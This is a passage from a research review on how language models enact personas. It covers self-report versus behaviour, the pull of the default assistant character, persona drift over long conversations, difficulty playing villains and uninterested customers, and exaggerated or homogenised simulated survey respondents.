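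Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether giving the model a stable identity, in the form of a persona, could restore the link between self-report and behaviour across conversations. They used 30 character descriptions that varied in demographics, occupation and personality. The personas made self-reports steadier across conversations in 75 per cent of the combinations of model and task. But they did not restore the link in any of the nine models that lacked it, and they weakened it in the two that had it. The correlation rose only from −.07 to .09 for conformity and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty.

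A persona prompt can therefore produce a character that describes itself consistently but whose descriptions are a poor guide to its behaviour. The experiment is less informative about trait words, because the personas were whole characters rather than single adjectives. It also measured whether self-reports predicted behaviour, which is different from whether the personas changed behaviour. For example, a cautious accountant persona could turn over fewer cards than a stuntman persona even if both personas' self-reports were poor predictors.

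### Choices that did follow the persona

*ActTraitBench* measured changes in choices more directly and tried to avoid tasks that have little to do with the trait. Its short situations were each written to target one narrow part of a Big Five trait, then tested on people who had also completed a personality questionnaire. Situations that failed to match the questionnaire were revised or replaced, and after three rounds there were 11 in which people's choices correlated with the intended trait.

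One situation tests sensitivity to art. The model is buying a plain but good cup for its desk for 99 points, and can add an "Artistic Upgrade Pack" that has no practical use. It gives the number of extra points it would pay, from 0 to 99, and then explains why in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the trait from 1 to 5 based on both answers.

For each of 14 models, the developers compared these scores with the model's self-ratings. Their measure of the gap is

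G = (1/5) Σ (Kᵢ − Dᵢ)²

where Kᵢ is the self-rating on trait i and Dᵢ is the score for its decisions. People had a gap of 0.445. Without a persona, 11 of the 14 models had a larger one. A small gap is not always a good sign, though. A tiny Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters had the smallest of all, 0.189, because both its self-ratings and its decisions stayed near the middle of the scale.

The developers then prompted the models to be high or low on each trait, with target scores of 4 and 2. In 12 of the 14 models, the decisions missed the targets by more than the self-ratings did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's self-ratings were off by 0.12 points on average and its decisions by 0.55. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 0.31 and 0.54.

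The same numbers also show that the personas affected the models' decisions, though less accurately than they affected the self-ratings. A model that ignored its persona and always scored x, somewhere between 2 and 4, would miss the high target by 4 − x and the low target by x − 2, so its average miss would be exactly 1 point. A constant score outside that range would give a larger average miss. All 14 models had an average miss below 1, and the mean was about 0.59.

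Part of this effect may be self-description, because the judge scores the explanation together with the amount paid. A model that writes enthusiastically about beauty but pays little extra for the cup could still score as artistic. The developers do not report the amounts separately, and comparing them would be a stricter test.

Without a persona, Qwen3-235B-thinking, which reasons before it answers, had the widest gap of the benchmark's four Qwen models, at 1.54. With personas, its decisions were closer to the targets than any other model's, with an average miss of 0.32. Reasoning may help a model apply a description it is given, even if it doesn't make the model's default description of itself more accurate. One model isn't enough evidence to establish this, especially since it was also the largest of the four.

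*The Personality Illusion* and *ActTraitBench* therefore disagree less than they seem to. The earlier study found that personas had almost no effect on two tasks loosely related to the traits, while the later one found a moderate effect on tasks chosen to match the traits. The simulated surgical chairs in Bai and colleagues' study also changed their decisions when the prompt described only their traits.

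### Reminding a model what it believes

If a self-report in the conversation influences what a model does next, researchers might be able to use that influence deliberately. *ActTraitBench* put the questionnaire and the decisions in one conversation for seven models, and the average gap fell from 0.890 to 0.419. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the fall, and one model's gap widened slightly.

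They also tried a prompt that makes the model answer three questions before deciding: what its traits are, which of them the situation involves, and how it should act to be consistent. This reduced the average gap by 21 per cent across 13 models. In a separate comparison on seven models, the three questions reduced the gap by 0.416, while a simple reminder of the persona reduced it by 0.330. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reminding the model of its persona.

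*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with the trust game, an economics experiment. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B each played the first player as 50 characters, whose profiles included age, education, politics and Big Five traits. The study also asked each model how it expected these attributes to affect trust or the amount sent.

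The models often predicted the order of a trait's effects correctly but misjudged their size. All three correctly ranked the levels of openness by how much their own characters would send. But when the researchers asked for predictions in dollars, the models greatly overestimated how much openness would matter. Their predictions of the share of variation in payments that openness would explain were off by about 55 percentage points. A model can thus correctly predict the direction of a trait's effect on a decision, yet show only a small part of that effect when it acts. The evidence is modest, since each character made one decision and short rankings can match by chance.

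Mannekote and colleagues then put each model's stated beliefs into its prompt before it played. The rank correlation between beliefs and behaviour rose from .50 to .80 in the larger Llama model and from .40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but fell from .40 to almost zero in Gemma. They also tried imposing beliefs, which they made by altering the model's own slightly, so that the two sets still correlated at .80. Behaviour correlated weakly with the imposed beliefs in all three models, at .30, −.14 and .08.

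The last result suggests that a model may act more readily on its own idea of "detached" than on a researcher's definition, even when the prompt includes that definition. This is an extrapolation, because the trust game tested beliefs about groups of people. All three models were also small or mid-sized by 2024 standards.

Models also had trouble forecasting their own moves. In a multi-round version of the game, they predicted how much a character would send to a partner with a fixed strategy. Their errors generally grew as they predicted further ahead, up to six rounds. A model's prediction of how its character will behave later in a conversation is therefore a poor substitute for running the conversation.

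### Traits in agents' recorded work

All of these experiments put models in invented situations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* instead uses records of agents doing tasks such as software engineering, research and customer dialogue. The researchers sampled 27,803 runs by 80 models and computed 318 features of what the agents did and how they wrote. They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and distinguished one model from another. Factor analysis reduced these to six traits, including "planful", "deliberate" and "energetic".

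The models differed consistently in how they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, stated what it would do next at almost every step, while GPT-5.1 tended to act without announcing a plan. But these differences were almost unrelated to how the models described themselves. The average absolute correlation between the six traits and self-reported Big Five scores was .11. Energetic agents, for example, were no more likely to call themselves extraverted (r = .07).

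Some of this weakness probably comes from the comparison. An agent counted as energetic if it wrote things like "let me check" and "Great, I can see", which captures little of extraversion, and debugging software offers few chances to be outgoing. The agents also had no assigned personality, so we cannot tell from the records whether a persona would have changed their work. But the mismatch between self-report and behaviour appears in these records too, so it is not simply a product of card games and moral dilemmas.

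### What a questionnaire can establish

A questionnaire is a useful first check of whether a model has picked up its persona and can identify the statements such a person would endorse. If a model with a "detached" persona agrees that it loves meeting people, there is a problem with the persona even before its behaviour in conversation is tested.

Personality questionnaires are an unsteady check on a model's traits because its answers can change with the order of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave questionnaires to 25 open models in 250 different question orders. They set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness, so the variation came mainly from the order. Larger models were steadier, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation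 above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. A trait score averages the answers to several questions. If the errors on eight questions were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.3/√8, or about 0.1. They are probably not independent, because each answer stays in the conversation and can influence later ones. Still, it would be easy to detect a persona that moves a trait from 2 to 4, though perhaps not a difference of a few tenths between two models or two wordings of a persona.

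Tosato and colleagues also found that reasoning made answers more variable, apparently because the models gave different justifications each time. Models answered more consistently when playing a Buddhist monk than as the default assistant, and less consistently when playing a character with schizophrenia. The study measured only self-reports, so it doesn't show whether the monk persona would also make their behavior more consistent.

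Training can make a model's questionnaire answers more consistent without making them match the personality it was asked to adopt. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained five small or older models on about 2,000 personal essays whose writers had taken a Big Five test. The training reduced the variation in questionnaire answers by roughly 15 to 33 per cent. The researchers then asked each model to take on each of the 32 combinations of high and low scores on the five traits. Guessing would reproduce one profile in full on average, and no model reproduced more than three, a number one model had already reached before any training.

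Rajput and colleagues conclude that a model's success on single traits can misleadingly suggest that it would succeed on a whole personality. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, since a model that gets each trait right 60 per cent of the time, independently, will get all five right about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵), or in two or three profiles out of 32. Anyone who wants a character who is detached, conscientious and calm should test those traits together. For a persona with only one trait, requiring all five to be right is stricter than necessary.

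### What judges and human raters can establish

A model judge reads what a persona wrote, so it is a better guide to enactment than a questionnaire. It scores how strongly a text expresses a trait according to a given set of instructions. *ActTraitBench* checked its judge by having four people score 200 responses with the same instructions. The judge's score matched the median human score exactly in 64 per cent of cases and was within one point of it in 98.5 per cent.

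Such agreement shows that the judge applies the instructions much as people would, but not that the instructions capture the trait, because people and the judge could be making the same mistake. The developers' evidence that the instructions capture the trait came from their human participants, whose scores in the 11 situations correlated with their questionnaire answers at between .21 and .54. These correlations may be somewhat too high, since the developers had discarded or rewritten the situations that did not work.

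Judges can also use a scale differently from people, such as by avoiding the extremes. The benchmark corrects for this by matching ranks. For example, a response that scores higher than 80 per cent of the judge's other scores receives the score at the 80th percentile of the human questionnaire results. This makes the two sets of scores comparable, but it doesn't fix the order if the judge ranked the responses wrongly.

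Human raters are the best source of evidence on whether people recognise a persona, which is often what matters. A trainee counsellor, for example, needs a simulated client who comes across as withdrawn, whatever its questionnaire scores. But recognition can vary with the setting. *ActTraitBench* cites a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which the relationship between chatbots' self-reported personality and the personality people perceived in them varied by task. If raters see little of a trait, the model could have failed to express it, or the task could have given it no opportunity to.

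Raters also respond to tone, so they can miss what a persona does, such as promising to help in Mixtral's 22-word reply. They would be more likely to notice the promise if asked "Did this parent offer to help?" instead of "How detached is this parent?" The first question is also easier to answer reliably.

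## The pull of the default assistant character

When Mixtral played an uninvolved parent, it promised to help with the homework, and simulated clients tended to open up too soon. Both errors made the character warmer than it should have been. Errors that so often go in the same direction probably share a cause, most likely post-training.

### How training favours a helpful reply

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe post-training as teaching a model to play one particular character. The model first learns to imitate sample conversations. People then compare alternative replies to the same message, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The chat model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers add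 a stage guided by a written specification.

Training on raters' preferences can produce a warm assistant without anyone asking for warmth at any stage. If a user asks how to add a half and a third, nearly every rater will prefer a reply that explains common denominators and offers another example to one that says "Ask your teacher." *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the product of such training as a model optimised for exhaustive, well-structured answers.

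A cold or withholding persona has to compete with this preference. In the usual mathematical account of preference training, the probability of reply y to prompt x becomes

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where p₀ is the probability before this stage, r is the reward, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier version. Suppose that, before this stage, a prompt describing an uninvolved parent makes "Ask your teacher" four times as likely as the explanation. If the reward then multiplies the relative odds of the explanation by ten, the explanation ends up 2.5 times as likely as the brush-off. The persona still has an effect, but most replies will be helpful.

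The reward also depends on the prompt. Raters who had seen the instruction to be uninvolved might have preferred the dismissive reply, and training would then have strengthened the persona. How strongly a model resists a cold persona should therefore depend on how much role-play its training included and on whether raters rewarded staying in character or being pleasant.

### What the default character is like

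*Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, describes a comparison of seven chat models with 70 people. Sophie Körner and colleagues gave both groups personality questionnaires and open questions in German, and questioned each model ten times. The models gave fairly stable answers and described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Human raters who read the open-ended answers also tended to score the models higher on every trait, especially emotional stability. Most of the models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-3, were already old when the press release came out.

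*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average questionnaire scores, from 1 to 5, for three generations of OpenAI models next to human data:

| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
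| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores about 1.6 human standard deviations above the average person in conscientiousness, 0.8 above in agreeableness and 1.1 below in neuroticism. Its extraversion is about average. If the scores mean for models what they mean for people, the default character is obliging but not especially outgoing, and a quiet persona should be easier for the model to enact than a disagreeable one.

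That condition may not hold. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out that psychologists validated these questionnaires on humans, and that it is unclear whether the questionnaires apply to language models. Models' self-reports are also a poor guide to how they behave.

However, behaviour shows a similar pattern. Researchers often have a chat model play a customer or user to test another model, and they can compare its messages with those of real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated and real users wrote about the same number of words per message, so simulated users don't always write longer messages. But the simulated users included words such as "please" and "thank you" in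 39 per cent of their messages, compared with 20 per cent for people, and asked questions about twice as often.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, prompted Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to play a confused mathematics student. The model asked a clarifying question in 75 per cent of its messages, compared with 37 per cent for real students, and misunderstood something in only 4 per cent, compared with 22 per cent. It handled confusion as a good assistant might, by noticing each gap in its knowledge and asking about it.

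### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues looked for the default character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. The models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which produced 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role.

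The researchers then averaged each model's internal activations over the remaining answers for each role, so that each role became a point in a mathematical space. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points differ most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end of the main direction, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The arrangement was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above .92.

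The main direction appears to measure how closely a role resembles the default assistant. When the models answered without a role, their average position was only 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role at the consultants' end. On the other leading directions, it was at least 27 per cent of the way in from either end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the average activations of the default assistant and of the fully played roles. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of models' internal features, uses a similar direction to measure how far a model has moved towards role-play, but does not treat it as the only possible one.

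Repeating the analysis with 240 traits gave a similar main direction, from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. "Calm" was among the traits closest to Gemma's default character, while "nonchalant" was among those furthest from Qwen's. A chat model may therefore enact "detached" more easily when it describes a calm referee than when it describes an indifferent, neglectful parent.

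The axis seems to exist in some form before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to push the corresponding base models towards the assistant end. When these models continued the phrase "My job is to", they wrote more often about supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often about religious callings. The assistant appears to be partly a composite of helpful people from ordinary writing.

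To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the three models, which were given no persona. The three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI and consciousness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell. Technical questions, requests for edits and practical how-to questions kept the models at the assistant end, while emotional disclosures, demands that they describe their inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away.

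The parent played by Mixtral repeatedly received homework requests, which are much like the messages that kept these models in their default character, though Lu and colleagues did not test Mixtral.

### A hundred rounds in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how long a persona lasts. Seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation ran for over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 per cent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for things like recipes and travel plans.

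The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. The persona prompt also stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from the conversation.

The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user was requesting tasks. The models got worse at matching the character's style, recalling the character's life and staying in character. Their Big Five scores moved away from the character's known profile and towards those of the same model without a persona. Their wording also became more like that of ordinary replies, and by the last round an algorithm found 41 per cent fewer word patterns that distinguished the two. Personas faded less in larger models, but still noticeably in the largest.

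Gemma 3 27B was supposed to be playing the vampire Lestat when it was asked what kind of drug crack is. After 102 rounds of interviews, it declined to answer, saying it was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant". After 102 rounds of tasks, it gave a plain explanation that also didn't sound much like Lestat.

Fading also occurs in conversations of ordinary length. Jeong and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, and treated the average difference in its activations as a direction for the user's role. This direction pointed away from most assistant-like traits, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", though only modestly. When the model played users in conversations of 20 to 40 messages, its activity along this direction weakened as the conversation went on.

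Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona description. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) supports this idea, since repeating the whole description during a conversation reduced drift. But dilution explains only why a persona weakens. The model then returns to its default character, rather than becoming incoherent or taking on some other character, which suggests that training also matters.

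Most of the study's eight characters are vivid people with distinctive ways of talking. A detached father has no catchphrases to lose, so his drift toward the default assistant would show up as longer replies and more offers of help, which the study did not count.

### Loosely tied, yet often returning

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. This seems to conflict with the finding that personas fade back into that character, and with results from Naous and colleagues, who prompted four chat models to play the user in a conversation. In one test, the user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer could not give it, but GPT-4o gave it 61 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 20 per cent.

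The findings are compatible if the latest message largely determines which character a model plays. An emotional message can easily move the model out of the assistant character, and a practical question can just as easily bring it back. Most conversations with chat models contain many practical questions, so the pull toward the assistant could look strong even if the model is only weakly attached to that character. This would also explain why personas faded faster when the user requested tasks.

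Some evidence does not fit this explanation. Personas also faded during interviews about the character, even though such interviews should have kept them in place. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations and found that the default assistant's manner can also drift during long coding sessions, substantially in some models, although a single reminder largely restored it. Under this explanation, coding should have kept the models steady, as it did in Lu and colleagues' much shorter conversations. Long conversations may therefore weaken any character, including the default one.

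*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also discusses the possibility that a model without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most. Simulated families consist entirely of models, so no human is there to object when the model playing the father becomes too kind.

Loose attachment to the assistant character is of limited help in playing a detached persona, because a model that moves away from the assistant does not necessarily move toward the intended character. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the assistant, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose. A detached character, such as a father who grunts from behind a newspaper, is very different from both the assistant and the speaker of that prose.

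### Drift or adaptation

If a model playing a detached father becomes talkative because his daughter is in hospital, it is adapting to her, and the persona has not drifted. Adaptation depends on what the partner says and should reverse when the subject changes, while drift grows with the length of the conversation. A test could separate them by having the daughter ask about homework before the hospital news, right after it, and again after some small talk.

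By this standard, some of what Lu and colleagues call drift may be adaptation. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well, but explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models seem to have been responding to each message more than moving steadily in one direction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results look more like drift because the test questions never changed, although the personas may also have been adapting to a user who repeatedly asked for recipes.

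A persona that never adapts is also unrealistic. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared how people and models playing users react when an assistant challenges or endorses an opinion they stated. The main simulator, a GPT model, varied its rate of pushback far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request instead. A second GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users.

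Whether the main simulator disputed a statement depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong than on whether the assistant contradicted the simulator's assigned opinion. The simulator even corrected that opinion itself. Limiting the simulated user's knowledge in the prompt restored much of the expected reaction. So the default assistant character's tendency toward accuracy can override a persona, as its warmth can.

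### Heroes, egoists and villains

If training favours kindness, models should have more trouble with characters who are less kind. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judge model listed the inconsistencies with the profile and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

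S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of these ratings, Dₘ is the largest one and T is the number of turns the character spoke. A character who spoke four times and had two inconsistencies, rated 3 and 2, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

| Moral level | Example of the type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning people who use questionable methods | 3.14 |
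| Egoists | People who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43 points, came between flawed but good characters and egoists. The drop from egoists to villains was only another 0.09. Selfishness therefore seems to cause most of the difficulty, and active malice adds little. The pattern persisted when Yi and colleagues reworded the prompt, and letting models reason before they answered did not help.

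Among the villains, the traits with the highest penalties were "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52). Yi and colleagues argue that these traits conflict most directly with training for honesty and helpfulness. Their figures make this less clear, because "loyal" had a higher penalty among the moral paragons (3.43) than "cruel" had among the villains (3.33). Each character also has several traits, so a penalty attributed to one trait may be due to another.

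The best-known example involves Maeve and Erawan, two scheming rulers in a fantasy novel. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their meeting into a shouting match, with insults, shoving and threats. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange in which each probed the other for weaknesses. Claude could evidently make characters unpleasant, but it failed to make them patient or secretive. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more than open aggression, but subtle manipulation may also be harder to write.

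### Unhelpful but not wicked

Detachment is not a vice, so results about villains may not apply to it. They might, though, because most of the drop occurs with egoists, and an egoist and an uninvolved parent both fail to put the other person first. But Yi and colleagues' egoists are also manipulative, which an uninvolved parent need not be.

The scores of individual villains don't show whether models struggle to play detached characters. John Beecham in *The Alienist*, who has the highest penalty, is "withdrawn", and two others in the worst five are "cold". But the villain with the lowest penalty, a minor character in *Les Misérables*, is "numb". All four are also cruel, so detachment may not explain their scores. The scoring formula also suits withdrawn characters poorly, because it gives a bonus for every turn they speak.

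Customers who lose interest are a better test because they are unhelpful to the salesperson without being wicked. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At up to three points in a conversation, a model received the customer's profile and the conversation so far, and wrote the customer's next message. A second model rated both the real message and the simulated one from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

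The simulated messages were too keen by 0.40 points for customers who did not pay, but by only 0.09 points for those who eventually did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25 per cent of their messages, compared with 13.5 per cent for simulated non-buyers. Real people said they were busy and stopped replying, while the simulated ones asked about the price. Chen attributes this to training that rewards an engaged conversation partner and contains few examples of people stalling or disappearing.

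This experiment shows that the default assistant character can make a model play someone as too engaged, even when the role involves no wrongdoing. It does not show a model failing to follow an instruction to be detached, because the prompt did not describe the customer as uninterested.

### Unwilling or unable

A model may fail to be cold because it lacks the ability, or because training has made cold replies unlikely even though it could write them. In the second case, a version from an earlier stage of training might do better. Giving the model permission to be cold or adjusting how it chooses its words might also help, but neither should help if the model lacks the ability.

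Jun and colleagues made the most direct comparison of training stages. They tested the open model OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. These are its scores for fidelity to the character's profile:

| | Moral characters | Immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| After preference training | 16.7 | 7.0 |

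Before this stage of training, the difference between the model's scores for playing moral and immoral characters was not statistically significant. Afterwards, its score for immoral characters had nearly halved from a moderate level, while its score for moral ones had risen slightly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a related effect, in which post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism that different pretraining data had produced.

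The lost ability also seems recoverable. Jun and colleagues ran two other models on each character's full profile and on a copy without the immoral parts, then amplified the difference between the two sets of predictions. Fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral-Small, without retraining. Telling Qwen3-8B to stay in character raised its overall score for immoral characters only from 18.9 to 19.7. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that immoral profiles may also be harder to play because they contain more conflict and manipulation.

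The best evidence on detachment comes from Chen. When Chen explicitly allowed the simulated customers to be uninterested, perfunctory or impatient, their average excess enthusiasm fell to a fifth of its previous size. The model could evidently write uninterested messages, and a sentence permitting them was enough to get it to do so.

Chen draws a more pessimistic conclusion, because the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly narrowed. The simulated buyers were now too cool, so the model seemed uninterested in the wrong places. But the model saw only the conversation so far, whereas real customers also knew how interested they were. Suppose two customers have the same profile and have said the same things, but only one will buy. Even a perfect simulator would write the same range of messages for both, so on average it would look too cool for the buyer and too keen for the non-buyer. Some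 of the remaining gap is therefore unavoidable, which makes the gap weak evidence that models cannot portray fading interest.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do better, as they should if lack of ability were the main problem. Larger models held their personas longer in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study. But GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4o mini at playing a user, both at staying in the role and at recognising when to end the conversation. On a 0-to-100 scale that rewards correct endings and penalises missed and premature ones, GPT-4o scored 1 and GPT-4o mini 15. A much smaller model that Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages scored 64. General chat rankings were also a poor guide to how well models played villains.

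Models can also be asked to write about a detached person instead of playing one. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), Kimi-K2.6 wrote dialogues for a "visibly checked out" character who keeps replies as short as politeness permits and hints at having somewhere else to be. Writing such a character may be easier than playing one because the coldness is directed at another character, not the user. If a model writes a convincingly distant father in a story but plays him as helpful in a live conversation, inability is a poor explanation for the difference.

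These results suggest that models are unwilling, rather than unable, to portray ordinary coldness. The case is less clear for subtle malice, where Claude's shouting match may reflect a lack of skill. The evidence from training stages concerns immoral characters, while the evidence from permission concerns customers whose prompts had not called them detached. Repeating the OLMo comparison with withdrawn but decent characters would connect the two. If OLMo also played these characters less faithfully after preference training, the cause would be a preference for engaged replies, not just an aversion to wickedness.

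## Exaggeration, sameness and side effects of persona prompts

The default assistant character usually makes a persona too weak. But even when the model does adopt a persona, it may exaggerate it, make different personas too similar, or change things the description shouldn't affect.

Suppose a shop tests its sales chatbot on customers simulated by a language model, one of whom is a thrifty retired nurse who needs a kettle. If she picks the same kettle in much the same words as a customer with no persona, the prompt has had no effect. If she haggles over two pence and talks of boiling water in an old tin, the model has reduced her to a stereotype of thrift. If a thrifty student and a thrifty plumber send the same message as the nurse, the model is producing one generic thrifty customer for all three personas. If the nurse picks a sensible, cheap kettle but can no longer add two prices, the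 prompt has had a side effect.

To detect exaggeration, an evaluator needs to know how real thrifty customers behave. Comparing personas with one another reveals sameness, and checking behaviour that the description does not mention reveals side effects. All three checks also require a simulated customer without a persona. Without one, the evaluator could easily confuse sameness with a prompt that has no effect, since both produce identical replies.

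### A measure of caricature

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang's *CoMPosT* introduced a way to measure caricature, defined as a portrayal that exaggerates the features that distinguish its subject from others. The method compares a persona's comments on a topic with two defaults: what an unspecified "person" says on the same topic, and what the persona says when given no topic.

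The method begins by training a classifier to tell the persona's comments from the unspecified person's. If the classifier fails, the persona has had no detectable effect and cannot be a caricature. If it succeeds, the researchers find the words that best distinguish the two defaults and use them to define a direction in a space that arranges texts by meaning, running from the topic's typical words to the persona's. The score is

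E = (s − sₜ) / (sₚ − sₜ)

where s is the average similarity between this direction and the persona's comments on the topic, sₜ is the same figure for the unspecified person, and sₚ is the figure for the persona without a topic. A score of 0 means that the persona sticks to the topic as closely as anybody would, and 1 means that it talks about itself as though there were no topic. If s is 0.2, sₜ is −0.2 and sₚ is 0.3, the score is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

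GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it played political and marginalised groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. For example, when it played a nonbinary person commenting on computers and electronics, it wrote mainly about identity.

The score compares a model only with itself, so it doesn't measure how often real people would bring up their identity. It also depends on vocabulary, so it may miss some exaggerated portrayals. A detached character who answers a question about computers by explaining how he keeps his distance from people would probably score high, but an equally overdone one who answers every question with a grunt might not.

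### Groups that are too far apart

Surveys allow a direct comparison between models and people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans and asked the models the questions those people had answered. The table shows results from a survey about climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is a ratio to the human value, so 1 is a perfect match.

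| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The personas clearly affected the models' answers, but too strongly. Simulated Democrats and Republicans disagreed more than real ones do, and each simulated party was too uniform. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, but it answered all the questions at once, which may have made its personas more rigid because models tend to stay consistent with earlier answers in their context.

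The simulated respondents also overreacted to news. In a separate experiment, reading a news item about an issue such as crime shifted real people's views on that issue by about 0.10 standard deviations. It shifted the views of Qwen's personas by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45.

The usual remedies did little to help. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding life stories. These weakened the excess correlations mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides 8.1 per cent of the time, while Qwen's personas switched 15 to 18 per cent of the time with these remedies.

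Giving each persona lasting quirks, such as being more conservative on climate than most people who share its politics, worked better. When Qwen's answers were about as consistent as people's, the quirks reduced the error in its correlations from 2.54 to 1.68. The error between two samples of real people was 1.10. The program assigned the quirks at random, so they make a simulated population more realistic without making any one persona a better copy of a particular person.

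*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when Llama 3.1 8B answered for 2,000 people from three socioeconomic groups. The study used a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when people's answers are closer to their own group's than to other groups'. Real respondents scored −0.02, so the groups overlapped almost completely, while simulated respondents scored 0.19. In a second experiment using a British survey, a prompt designed to counter stereotypes made variety within groups less realistic in two small models and only slightly more realistic in a third.

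### Persona collapse

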